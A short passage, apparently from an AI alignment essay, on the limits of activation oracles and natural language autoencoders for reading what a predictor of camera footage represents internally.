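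Failures in the best case are therefore more informative about the worst case than successes are. Blind spots and invented details appear even when the reader and the model share a language, and there is no reason to expect fewer when they don't. The successes are still useful for supervising present models, which may keep using mostly human concepts as they become more capable. But they are weak evidence about a predictor that has learned its own variables from sensor data, and none of these tests of oracles and autoencoders covered a concept that had stopped applying.

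Natural language autoencoders would be hard to train on a predictor of camera footage. Their training starts with summaries of the text that produced each activation, because without this step the descriptions are nonsense. The predictor's activations don't come from text. People could write summaries of the footage instead, but those would teach the autoencoder to describe what a viewer sees rather than what the predictor represents.
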